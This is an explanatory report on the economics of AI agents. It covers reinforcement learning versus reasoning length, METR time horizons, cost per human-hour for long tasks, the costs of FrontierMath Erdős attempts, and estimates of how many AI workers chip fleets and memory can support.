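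The opposite result was more common, especially in mathematics. RL usually raised the success rate on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a change in the strategies a model tries. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy and found an average of 3.24 strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after. Concentrating on strategies that usually work helps on most problems, but it can remove a rare strategy that a few problems need.

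After reinforcement learning (RL), about 13% of the model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. That doesn't prove RL taught the model anything new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

RL can save a lot of inference compute even if it only makes existing strategies more common. If it raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 10%, the expected number of attempts needed for a success falls from 1,000 to 10, and the user has far fewer wrong answers to reject. Compute used once in training then replaces compute used on every task. The experiment is a limited test of Denain's claim, though, because the models were small, the RL was brief, and METR's tasks are long jobs rather than puzzles.

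### New models at low effort against old models at high effort

If recent gains came mainly from longer reasoning, a new model at low effort should do no better than an older one at high effort. Two of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks allow this comparison. For ARC-AGI-2, the older result comes from *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) and the newer ones from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

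| Model and setting | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |

At low effort, Opus 4.8 scored about 25 points more than Opus 4.5 and cost 24% less.

Ord's method of splitting a gain also works on these figures, with dollars in place of tokens. Linear interpolation between Opus 4.8's low and medium settings gives a score of about 69.5% at $2.20, the cost of the older result and 32 points above it. Moving from there to high effort adds fewer than 3 points. More than 90% of the improvement therefore came without extra spending, whereas longer output accounted for 63% to 92% of Sonnet 3.7's gain.

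This comparison covers one benchmark and one pair of models, and it leaves out Opus 4.8's maximum setting, which did not finish the test because of timeouts. But the gap at low effort is too large for the choice of interpolation to matter.

On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's models show a similar jump. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that this was at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, its worst result with the standard test software that ARC Prize uses to compare developers. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 62.7% at maximum effort.

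Effort still made a large difference for Astra, but more effort didn't mean a higher cost. The low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the maximum-effort run $26,000. This is probably because a model that thinks too little makes more useless moves, and each move requires another call.

The software around the model mattered even more, and improving it can raise scores without better training or more spending per task. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose while it wrote fewer tokens.

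Comparing models at the same effort setting only roughly controls for spending, because "high" can mean more thinking in one model than in another. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort, 16 points above Opus 4.8, also at high effort. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model's top results cost slightly more than those of earlier leading models, so some of the gain may have come from extra spending.

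Token counts give a more direct comparison. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort used 15,000 output tokens per task on its Intelligence Index, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol scored 58.9 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 54.8. OpenAI reports that on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, Sol scored 73.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% with a similar number of output tokens.

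These comparisons count against Ord's forecast that most further gains would require far more reasoning tokens. They don't test his estimate of the return on RL, because a new model can also have better data, more pre-training or a different design. Ord warned in October 2025 that comparing public models would credit RL with all of these improvements. Testing his estimate would require training curves like those OpenAI showed for o1 and o3, with only the amount of RL varying.

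A gain from training can still reduce the number of AI workers that the same chips can run if it comes from a larger model, which needs more computation per token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of Astra's higher price per token reflects a larger model and how much is profit, so we can't tell from Astra's higher score at low effort how many more tasks the same chips could complete.

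## Does an hour of human-equivalent work cost more as tasks get longer?

For any one model, an hour of human-equivalent work costs more as tasks approach the limit of what the model can do. It is much less clear whether the cost rises from one generation of models to the next, because the main evidence for a rise is a single chart published in 2025.

The number of AI workers shrinks only if a ten-hour task costs an AI more than ten times as much as a one-hour task. The cost ratio builds on Ryan Greenblatt's comparison with human costs, which Epoch AI cites:

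cost ratio = AI's cost for a task / cost of a human doing the same task

If an engineer charges $120 an hour and an AI does a one-hour task for $6, the cost ratio is 5%. If the AI does a ten-hour task for $60, the ratio is still 5%. If the ten-hour task costs $600 instead, the ratio is 50% and, assuming prices follow computation, the same chips do a tenth as much human-equivalent work. METR (2026) lists the inverse ratio, human cost divided by AI cost, and notes that it remains useful even when AI beats humans at every level of spending.

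The AI's cost has to include its failures. METR takes a formula for this from Erol and colleagues:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / probability of success

If an attempt costs $6 and succeeds half the time, each success costs $12 on average. This assumes that retries are independent and that somebody can tell which attempts worked.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known data on long tasks come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take around 30 hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful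 attempts.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log T − log h))

Here p is the chance of success, h is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and T, the task length at which that chance is 50%, called the time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

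The cost ratio depends directly on the human times, which are probably too long because METR's contractors started each task without background knowledge of the project. When METR tried the method on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. An AI that costs 10% as much as a contractor would cost 50% to 180% as much as a maintainer on the same wage.

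METR also doesn't give a cost for its headline horizons. They are meant to show the best a model can do, so METR gives each model enough tokens for its success rate to stop improving. Some runs use only slightly more tokens than that, and others use many times more. METR explained this to Ord when he asked for its cost data in late 2025. Total spending therefore can't show how much a given level of performance required.

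### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

METR published a chart with its evaluation of GPT-5 showing how long a task several models could handle at different levels of spending. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used this chart to estimate what he calls the hourly cost, which is the cost of one attempt at a task the model completes half the time, divided by the hours a human would need for that task.

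Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on one diagonal line. For each model, Ord found the diagonal with the lowest hourly cost that touched the model's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because beyond it each extra dollar adds less task length. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more increases task length by only 1%.

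The human curve on the chart works out at $120 an hour. Dividing Ord's figures by that gives these cost ratios:

| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per human-hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | start of the final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
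| o3 | sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 292% |

An attempt by GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. All the figures are per attempt, and half of the attempts fail, so the cost per success would be at least double.

Ord found that the models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He concluded that there was moderate evidence of an exponential rise in hourly costs, and that part of the growth in METR's time horizons came from increases in spending that could not continue. If so, practical use of AI agents would fall further and further behind the horizons METR reports.

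Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some curves jump at the end because a model did not give its answer until the last moment. The prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates based on o1, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. He later described the result in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* as weak evidence of a noisy trend.

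The evidence that hourly cost rises within each model is stronger than the evidence for a trend between models. METR's figures for GPT-5 rise ninefold, from $13 to $120, and they would still rise ninefold if METR had overestimated the model's prices, because both figures would fall by the same factor. But any model whose performance levels off will show such an increase near its limit, so the increase does not imply that next year's model will cost more for the same task. Grok 4, one of the newest models on the chart, had the same lowest hourly cost as the much older Sonnet 3.5.

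### Failure rates and the cost of long tasks

Long tasks cost more partly because they offer more chances to fail. Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This would happen if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any step meant failing the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

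Assume that an attempt costs c for each hour the task would take a human, so an attempt at a task twice as long costs twice as much.

- An attempt at a task of length h costs c × h.
- It succeeds with probability 2^(−h/T).
- The cost per success is therefore c × h × 2^(h/T).
- Dividing by h gives a cost per human-hour of c × 2^(h/T).

An hour of human-equivalent work costs 2c at the model's horizon (h = T), 4c at twice the horizon, and 8c at three times the horizon.

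If the human wage is w, the AI is cheaper for tasks shorter than T × log₂(w / c). When w is $120, c is $7.50 and T is two hours, the limit is eight hours. Halving the AI's price, c, raises the limit to ten hours, while doubling T raises it to sixteen. For this reason, *Agent economics*, a forum post that combined Ord's half-life with inference prices, concluded that cheaper inference alone can't do much to extend the range of tasks worth giving to agents. Its author revised the model after a comment from Ord.

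The constant failure rate is probably wrong, though. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. In this section's notation the chance of success becomes

2^(−(h/T)^k)

and k = 1 gives Ord's original model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result. The estimates for AI models cluster around k = 0.6, and every one of them is significantly below 1. An agent that has already got through much of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start. For humans k is about 0.37, so people lose less of their reliability on very long tasks than a model with the same horizon does.

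METR's own logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, according to Ord. The two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply that β is about 1, which makes the chance of success 1 / (1 + h/T). The three curves have very different consequences for the cost per human-hour:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth of T | 1.07c | 1.19c | 1.1c |
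| T | 2c | 2c | 2c |
| 3 × T | 8c | 3.8c | 4c |
| 10 × T | 1,024c | 16c | 11c |

At ten times the horizon, the exponential model puts the cost about a hundred times higher than METR's curve does. With METR's curve, cost per human-hour grows only linearly with task length. It rises with length under all three models. There is little data on tasks far beyond a model's horizon, so the last row is mostly extrapolation.

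The cost of an attempt may also grow faster than the length of the task, since agents process their whole history again on every turn. In the earlier caching example, doubling the number of turns multiplied the input cost by 3.6. If an agent needs twice as many turns for twice the work, c would rise and its success rate would fall.

### What a new model with a longer horizon changes

A new model can cost more per attempt and still be cheaper for long tasks. Take an old model with a horizon of two hours that costs $10 per human-hour attempted, and a new one with a horizon of six hours that costs $20. With a constant failure rate, an hour of successful work costs:

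| Task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $14 | $22 |
| 3 hours | $28 | $28 |
| 6 hours | $80 | $40 |
| at the model's own horizon | $20 | $40 |

The last row corresponds to Ord's measure, adjusted for failures. It doubles from the old model to the new one, but the new model's figure is for tasks three times as long. A customer with six-hour tasks pays half as much as before, and a customer with one-hour tasks can keep using the old model.

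Epoch AI raises a similar objection to Ord's analysis. The analysis includes only models that were among the best available at release, so it can't show how quickly a task becomes cheaper afterwards. If Epoch AI's estimate of a 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost applied here, two-hour tasks that cost $120 per human-hour with GPT-5 would cost $12 to $24 per human-hour a year later. But the evidence that costs fall this fast on long software tasks is weak.

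Some evidence suggests that new models mainly extend the horizon. METR quotes McFadyen and colleagues (2026), who compared generations of models at different levels of spending and found that the gains came mostly from "greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". In the terms used here, T has grown more than c has fallen. Even if c stays the same, a longer T lowers the cost per success for tasks of every length.

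By Ord's test, an hour of human-equivalent work costs more only if the cost of tasks grows faster than their length. If the best agents handle tasks three times as long each year and the cost of those tasks also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. His chart ends with GPT-5, whose horizon METR estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The chart therefore doesn't show whether cost grew as fast as length over the period in which horizons grew the most.

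A commenter in Ord's discussion thread questioned the comparison with wages because it values a two-hour task at exactly twice a one-hour task, when longer pieces of finished work may be worth more than that. If so, expensive agents would be easier to justify, but the same chips still could not run any more of them.

### Retries, checkpoints and unfinished work

The formula for cost per success assumes that retries are independent and have the same chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 show how misleading that assumption can be. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

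Suppose there are three tasks: one the model always solves, one it always fails, and one it solves half the time. One attempt at each gives 1.5 successes on average, or two attempts per success, as the formula predicts. Retrying the failures takes another 1.5 attempts on average and adds only 0.25 successes, or six attempts per extra success. A third round takes ten attempts per extra success, because a growing share of the attempts goes to the task the model can't do. The tasks counted as "always failed" may include a few that the model can occasionally solve. With six runs per task, METR's current number, a task that the model solves 5% of the time has a 74% chance of showing no successes.

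Ord had anticipated part of this, noting that even if each task has a constant failure rate, averaging easy and hard tasks produces a success curve that falls more slowly than an exponential. The slower fall makes long tasks look cheaper on average because some of them are easy, but it doesn't make the hard ones affordable.

Checkpoints help more than blind retries. Someone verifies each piece of the task before the agent continues, so a failure wastes only the work on that piece. The table shows this for a six-hour task, using the old model above (T = 2 hours, c = $10) and $30 per review. Amounts are rounded to the nearest $5.

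| Number of pieces | Cost of running the model | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | $240 | $720 |
| 2 | $170 | $170 | $340 |
| 3 | $120 | $180 | $300 |
| 6 | $85 | $255 | $340 |

Dividing the work into three two-hour pieces cuts the model's cost per human-hour from 8c to 2c. With six pieces, the extra reviews cost more than the shorter pieces save. If software can do the checking for almost nothing, as with a good set of tests, smaller pieces keep lowering the cost per human-hour toward c.

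Some work is hard to divide in this way. METR excludes tasks that can be split into independent parts, since a thousand one-hour math problems are just a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another. A reviewer can approve the first two hours of such work and not discover a mistake in them until the fifth hour.

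An agent would also cost less to run if it stopped as soon as it failed. Under the constant-rate model, the cost per human-hour at three times the horizon would then be about 3.4c instead of 8c, because many failures come early. Current agents are poor at recognising when they have failed, and the token counts above showed that some programming agents use the most tokens on tasks they never solve.

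The customer can also hand a failed task to a person, which puts a ceiling on the cost. At three times the horizon the agent has a 12.5% chance of success. One attempt at $10 per human-hour, followed by a $120-an-hour engineer if it fails, costs

10 + 0.875 × 120 = $115 per human-hour

That is slightly less than the cost of the engineer alone. If the failed attempt leaves enough usable work to save the engineer half the time, the figure drops to $62.50. Retrying until the model succeeds would cost $80, assuming it can succeed at all. So a failed attempt is worth much more when it produces a draft somebody can finish than when it produces a proof with a gap.

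### When the human becomes cheaper

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (July 2026) proposes a measure that gives credit for partial progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers cut the time needed to train a small language model. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, and METR used a figure of roughly $2,500. It then ran agents on the code as it stood in March 2026, when people had already optimised it heavily.

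The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At around $10,000 per run, each percentage point cost roughly $10,000 with GPT-5.5 and $6,700 with Opus 4.8. Their cost ratios over the whole run were therefore about 4 and 2.7, although both were competitive with humans for the first few thousand dollars.

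METR's explanation, which differs from the half-life model, is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, and spending more after it has found them achieves little. A second run starting from the improved code would then not repeat the gain. People run out of ideas more slowly, so their cost per unit of progress stays steadier over a large budget.

These ratios are a poor measure of the cost of reasoning itself, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the bill in most runs. METR thinks its setup ran too many of these experiments. The remainder, perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 per run, went to the model's tokens, and the same improvement would have cost about that much in human labour. METR also expects that a more efficient setup would barely change the horizon, because the agents' curves had flattened. These results cover only agents working alone and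 do not include the newest models of that summer.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Attempts at unsolved mathematics show what models spend at the edge of their ability. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time.

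GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. The two solutions look cheap until one adds the 66 failures at $300 each:

(66 × 300 + 218 + 247) / 2 ≈ $10,100 per success

The actual cost was higher because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and the software counted spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ended up costing between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. Their figure of roughly $20,000 for the run is consistent with attempts stopping at $300, but the actual costs they give add up to about $37,000.

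Further attempts used larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

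The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest paid for failed attempts, including 172 at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

The results split in the same way as METR's for GPT-5: the model solved two conjectures on every attempt, three on some attempts, and most on none. If every attempt had instead had a 3% chance of success, 172 attempts would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one solution. Extra spending did help on the three conjectures that were solved only some of the time, and four of the successful attempts cost more than $300. A customer who could pick out the tractable conjectures in advance would pay a few hundred dollars per success. Nobody could, so the price of a solution includes the cost of finding problems the model can solve.

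These results have no cost ratio because nobody knows how long a mathematician would need. At $120 an hour, $10,000 buys about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. An expert would be unlikely to settle one of these conjectures in that time, since most had received decades of attention, and Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that the price may be considered modest. Requiring a Lean proof also raises the price. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, where the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

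Within weeks, AI could solve more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the 17 were ones that Astra had failed to solve in any of the attempts Epoch AI reported on 1 September.

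## How many AI workers can a fixed fleet run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A year later, it estimated that the memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could support up to 171 million agents running the best models. An agent here is a running session, which may do much more or much less work than one person.

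### The formula

The calculation is a single division:

AI workers = tokens the fleet produces per day / tokens needed for one human working day

For a fleet that produces 19 trillion tokens a day, Epoch AI's central figure for OpenAI, the result depends on token use as follows:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Tokens per 8-hour day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 240,000 | 79 million |
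| 100,000 | 800,000 | 24 million |
| 1 million | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| 10 million | 80 million | 240,000 |

If each human-hour of work takes ten times as many tokens, a fixed fleet can run only a tenth as many AI workers. In METR's data, GPT-5's cost per human-hour was about nine times as high on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks. If its token use rose in proportion, a fleet that could run 7 million AI workers on the shorter tasks could run about 760,000 on the longer ones.

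Doubling a model's active parameters also halves the number of AI workers a fixed fleet can run, unless the larger model needs half as many tokens for the same work.

The fleet's token total and the number of tokens needed for a working day must either both include cached tokens or both exclude them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on the marketplace OpenRouter come from cached prompts. If only the fleet's total included cached tokens, the formula would overstate the number of workers by a factor of at least 6.7.

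### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated the fleet's output in two ways, one of which started from the hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and 44% of them were running models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieved 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5.

The other started from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate this would have reached 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for developers who use the models through their own software:

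4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, Epoch AI compared this with the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models reportedly processed in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI says 35). The check is weak because Google's total probably includes text the models read as well as text they wrote.

OpenAI was also already using these 20 trillion tokens a day to serve ChatGPT's users and its other customers, so it would have had to turn that traffic away to put 7 million AI workers on other tasks.

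Epoch AI again used two methods to estimate the number of tokens in a working day. One starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that comes to 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million AI workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts. For instance, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

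The second method used METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, the fleet could run 2.4 million to 24 million AI workers. By this measure, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens to do an hour of human work as a person thinks in an hour.

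The combined median of 7 million implies 2.7 million tokens per working day. That is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, so the central estimate is essentially an estimate for software work. Based on the same data, an hour-long task would cost $1 to $10 at GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

GPT-5 doesn't always succeed at hour-long tasks. Its time horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes. On METR's type of curve, which relates success rate to task length, that implies a success rate of about 70% if the curve is as steep as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Epoch AI's token counts are for single attempts, including the compute used on failed attempts lowers the estimate from 7 million AI workers to about 5 million.

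The other correction is larger. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A task rated at one hour therefore replaces only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work, which would reduce the estimate of 7 million AI workers to between 390,000 and 1.4 million.

Even the low end of that range is large compared with the number of people who do AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers have around 10,000 staff in total. But it also says 7 million AI workers would be few compared with the world's workforce, too few to cause explosive economic growth even if AI could fully replace people.

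### Brains and training chips

An older way to estimate the number of AI workers ignores tokens and compares the fleet with the human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, then a fleet that delivers 10^25 FLOP a day matches

10^25 / (10^15 × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. The brain figure also counts 24 hours of activity a day, while the token figure counts an eight-hour shift. If both used eight hours, the brain method would give about 350,000 AI workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

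Nobody knows how many FLOP per second a brain performs, and a model need not use as many to do the same work. At the speed of human thought, a little over 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 would use 200 to 1,200 times less computation than the estimate for the brain. Basing the count on the brain estimate therefore gives fewer AI workers.

Other early estimates started from the chips that a developer had used for training. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the hardware that had trained it:

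1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
2. GPT-4 needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second.
3. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, this makes 300,000 copies.

Davidson expected the number to grow about tenfold with each generation, because training computation was growing faster than the computation per token. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested in 2024 that there might be 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do any professional's job. He assumed the price per token of the best models would stay roughly flat.

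Neither Davidson nor Aschenbrenner allowed for an increase in tokens per task. Davidson's 10 tokens a second is 36,000 an hour, and GPT-5 used about 3 to 28 times that for an hour of work on METR's tasks. Aschenbrenner could be right about the price per token and still overestimate the number of AI workers if each task took many more tokens.

### Why long contexts make memory the limit

A count of FLOP also leaves out memory, which matters most for agents. To write each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, which holds stored results for the session's whole context (the text so far). Many sessions can share the same parameters, but each needs its own cache.

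Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second. If the rack runs B sessions at once and each receives one new token, the memory needs at least

time = (500 GB + B × cache per session) / 576 TB per second

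With about 8,500 tokens of context, the cache takes up 0.28 gigabytes per session. It grows in proportion to the context, so at 128,500 tokens it takes up 4.2 gigabytes. For 1,000 sessions this gives:

| Context | Memory read for each round of tokens | Time | Most tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 tokens | 0.78 TB | 1.4 ms | 740,000 |
| 128,500 tokens | 4.7 TB | 8.2 ms | 122,000 |

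The same rack, with the same FLOP, produces a sixth as many tokens when contexts are long. These token rates are upper limits, since Epoch AI found that real systems achieve only about 30% of their rated memory speed. Memory capacity also limits the number of sessions. After loading the parameters, the rack has room for about 46,000 short sessions but only about 3,000 long ones.

Epoch AI used a fuller version of this model to estimate the output of all the Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200) that existed at the end of 2025. Together, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion for requests with 25,000, and 500 million for requests with 128,000.

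Memory explains only part of that 40-fold fall. A long request also gives the chips 16 times as much input to process for the same 1,000 tokens of output. The total of input and output tokens falls less than threefold, from 180 billion a second to about 65 billion. An agent that reuses cached text avoids most of the input processing, but not the demands on memory.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips by how much agent work they can serve. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the index assumes a model with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process per request. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times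 as much agent work as its older H200, a far bigger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic speed.

The apparent growth of the world's fleet depends on the measure used. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The agent-work figure comes from a theoretical index, and when Epoch AI checked the index against measurements of the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output.

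The estimate for OpenAI implicitly includes the effect of memory in its assumption that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed. Chips that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory would be at the low end. If switching from short chats to long agent sessions lowered OpenAI's rate from 15% to 5%, the same chips would produce a third as many tokens and support a third as many AI workers.

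### Concurrent agents

In Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run at once from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. They calculated how many GB300-type chips the shipments from 2025 through 2027 could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running the best models.

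Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. A session can run for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They point out that this compares only hours, and that agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

According to NVIDIA, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis counts concurrent agents by replaying recorded programming sessions and simulating the delays while software tools run. The score is the number of sessions the hardware can run at once at a required speed. Because the benchmark tests hardware, it doesn't measure whether an agent finishes its task or how many tokens it would need.

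To turn agents into workers, one needs their speed and the tokens in a human working day:

AI workers per agent = tokens per second × 86,400 / tokens needed for one human working day

In its study of the world's chips, Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. An agent that wrote at this speed without a break would produce 3 million tokens a day. Given GPT-5's range of token use on METR's tasks, that agent would equal between 0.4 and 3.8 AI workers. The 33 to 171 million agents would equal 12 to 65 million AI workers at the high end of token use and 125 to 650 million at the low end. If each AI worker needed 80 million tokens a day, they would equal only 1.2 to 6.5 million. Real agents spend time waiting for tools, which lowers all these figures.

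The choice of model changes the count as much as the token range does. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 11 times as many as with the best models. Whether those agents would get more work done depends on how many of the same tasks V4 Pro can complete and how many tokens it needs for them.

The estimate also includes every company's chips worldwide, some of which could go unused if data centres are built late. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. With the same share of this hardware, the three companies could run roughly 7 to 51 million agents.

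There may not be enough paying customers for that many agents. Li and Bye assumed that only a fifth of the hardware would earn money from running models, and found that this fifth would still bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that or prices fall, many of the agents will go unused.

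### Copies and speed in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates that by the end of that year the leading company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times the speed of human thought. The copies would use 6% of the company's computing capacity, mostly chips designed to run models.

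The detailed table in the same document lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027, or 22 trillion tokens a day. The summary's million copies at 500 words a second would produce about 58 trillion, 2.6 times as many. Even the lower figure exceeds Epoch AI's 19 trillion for all of OpenAI's services in 2025.

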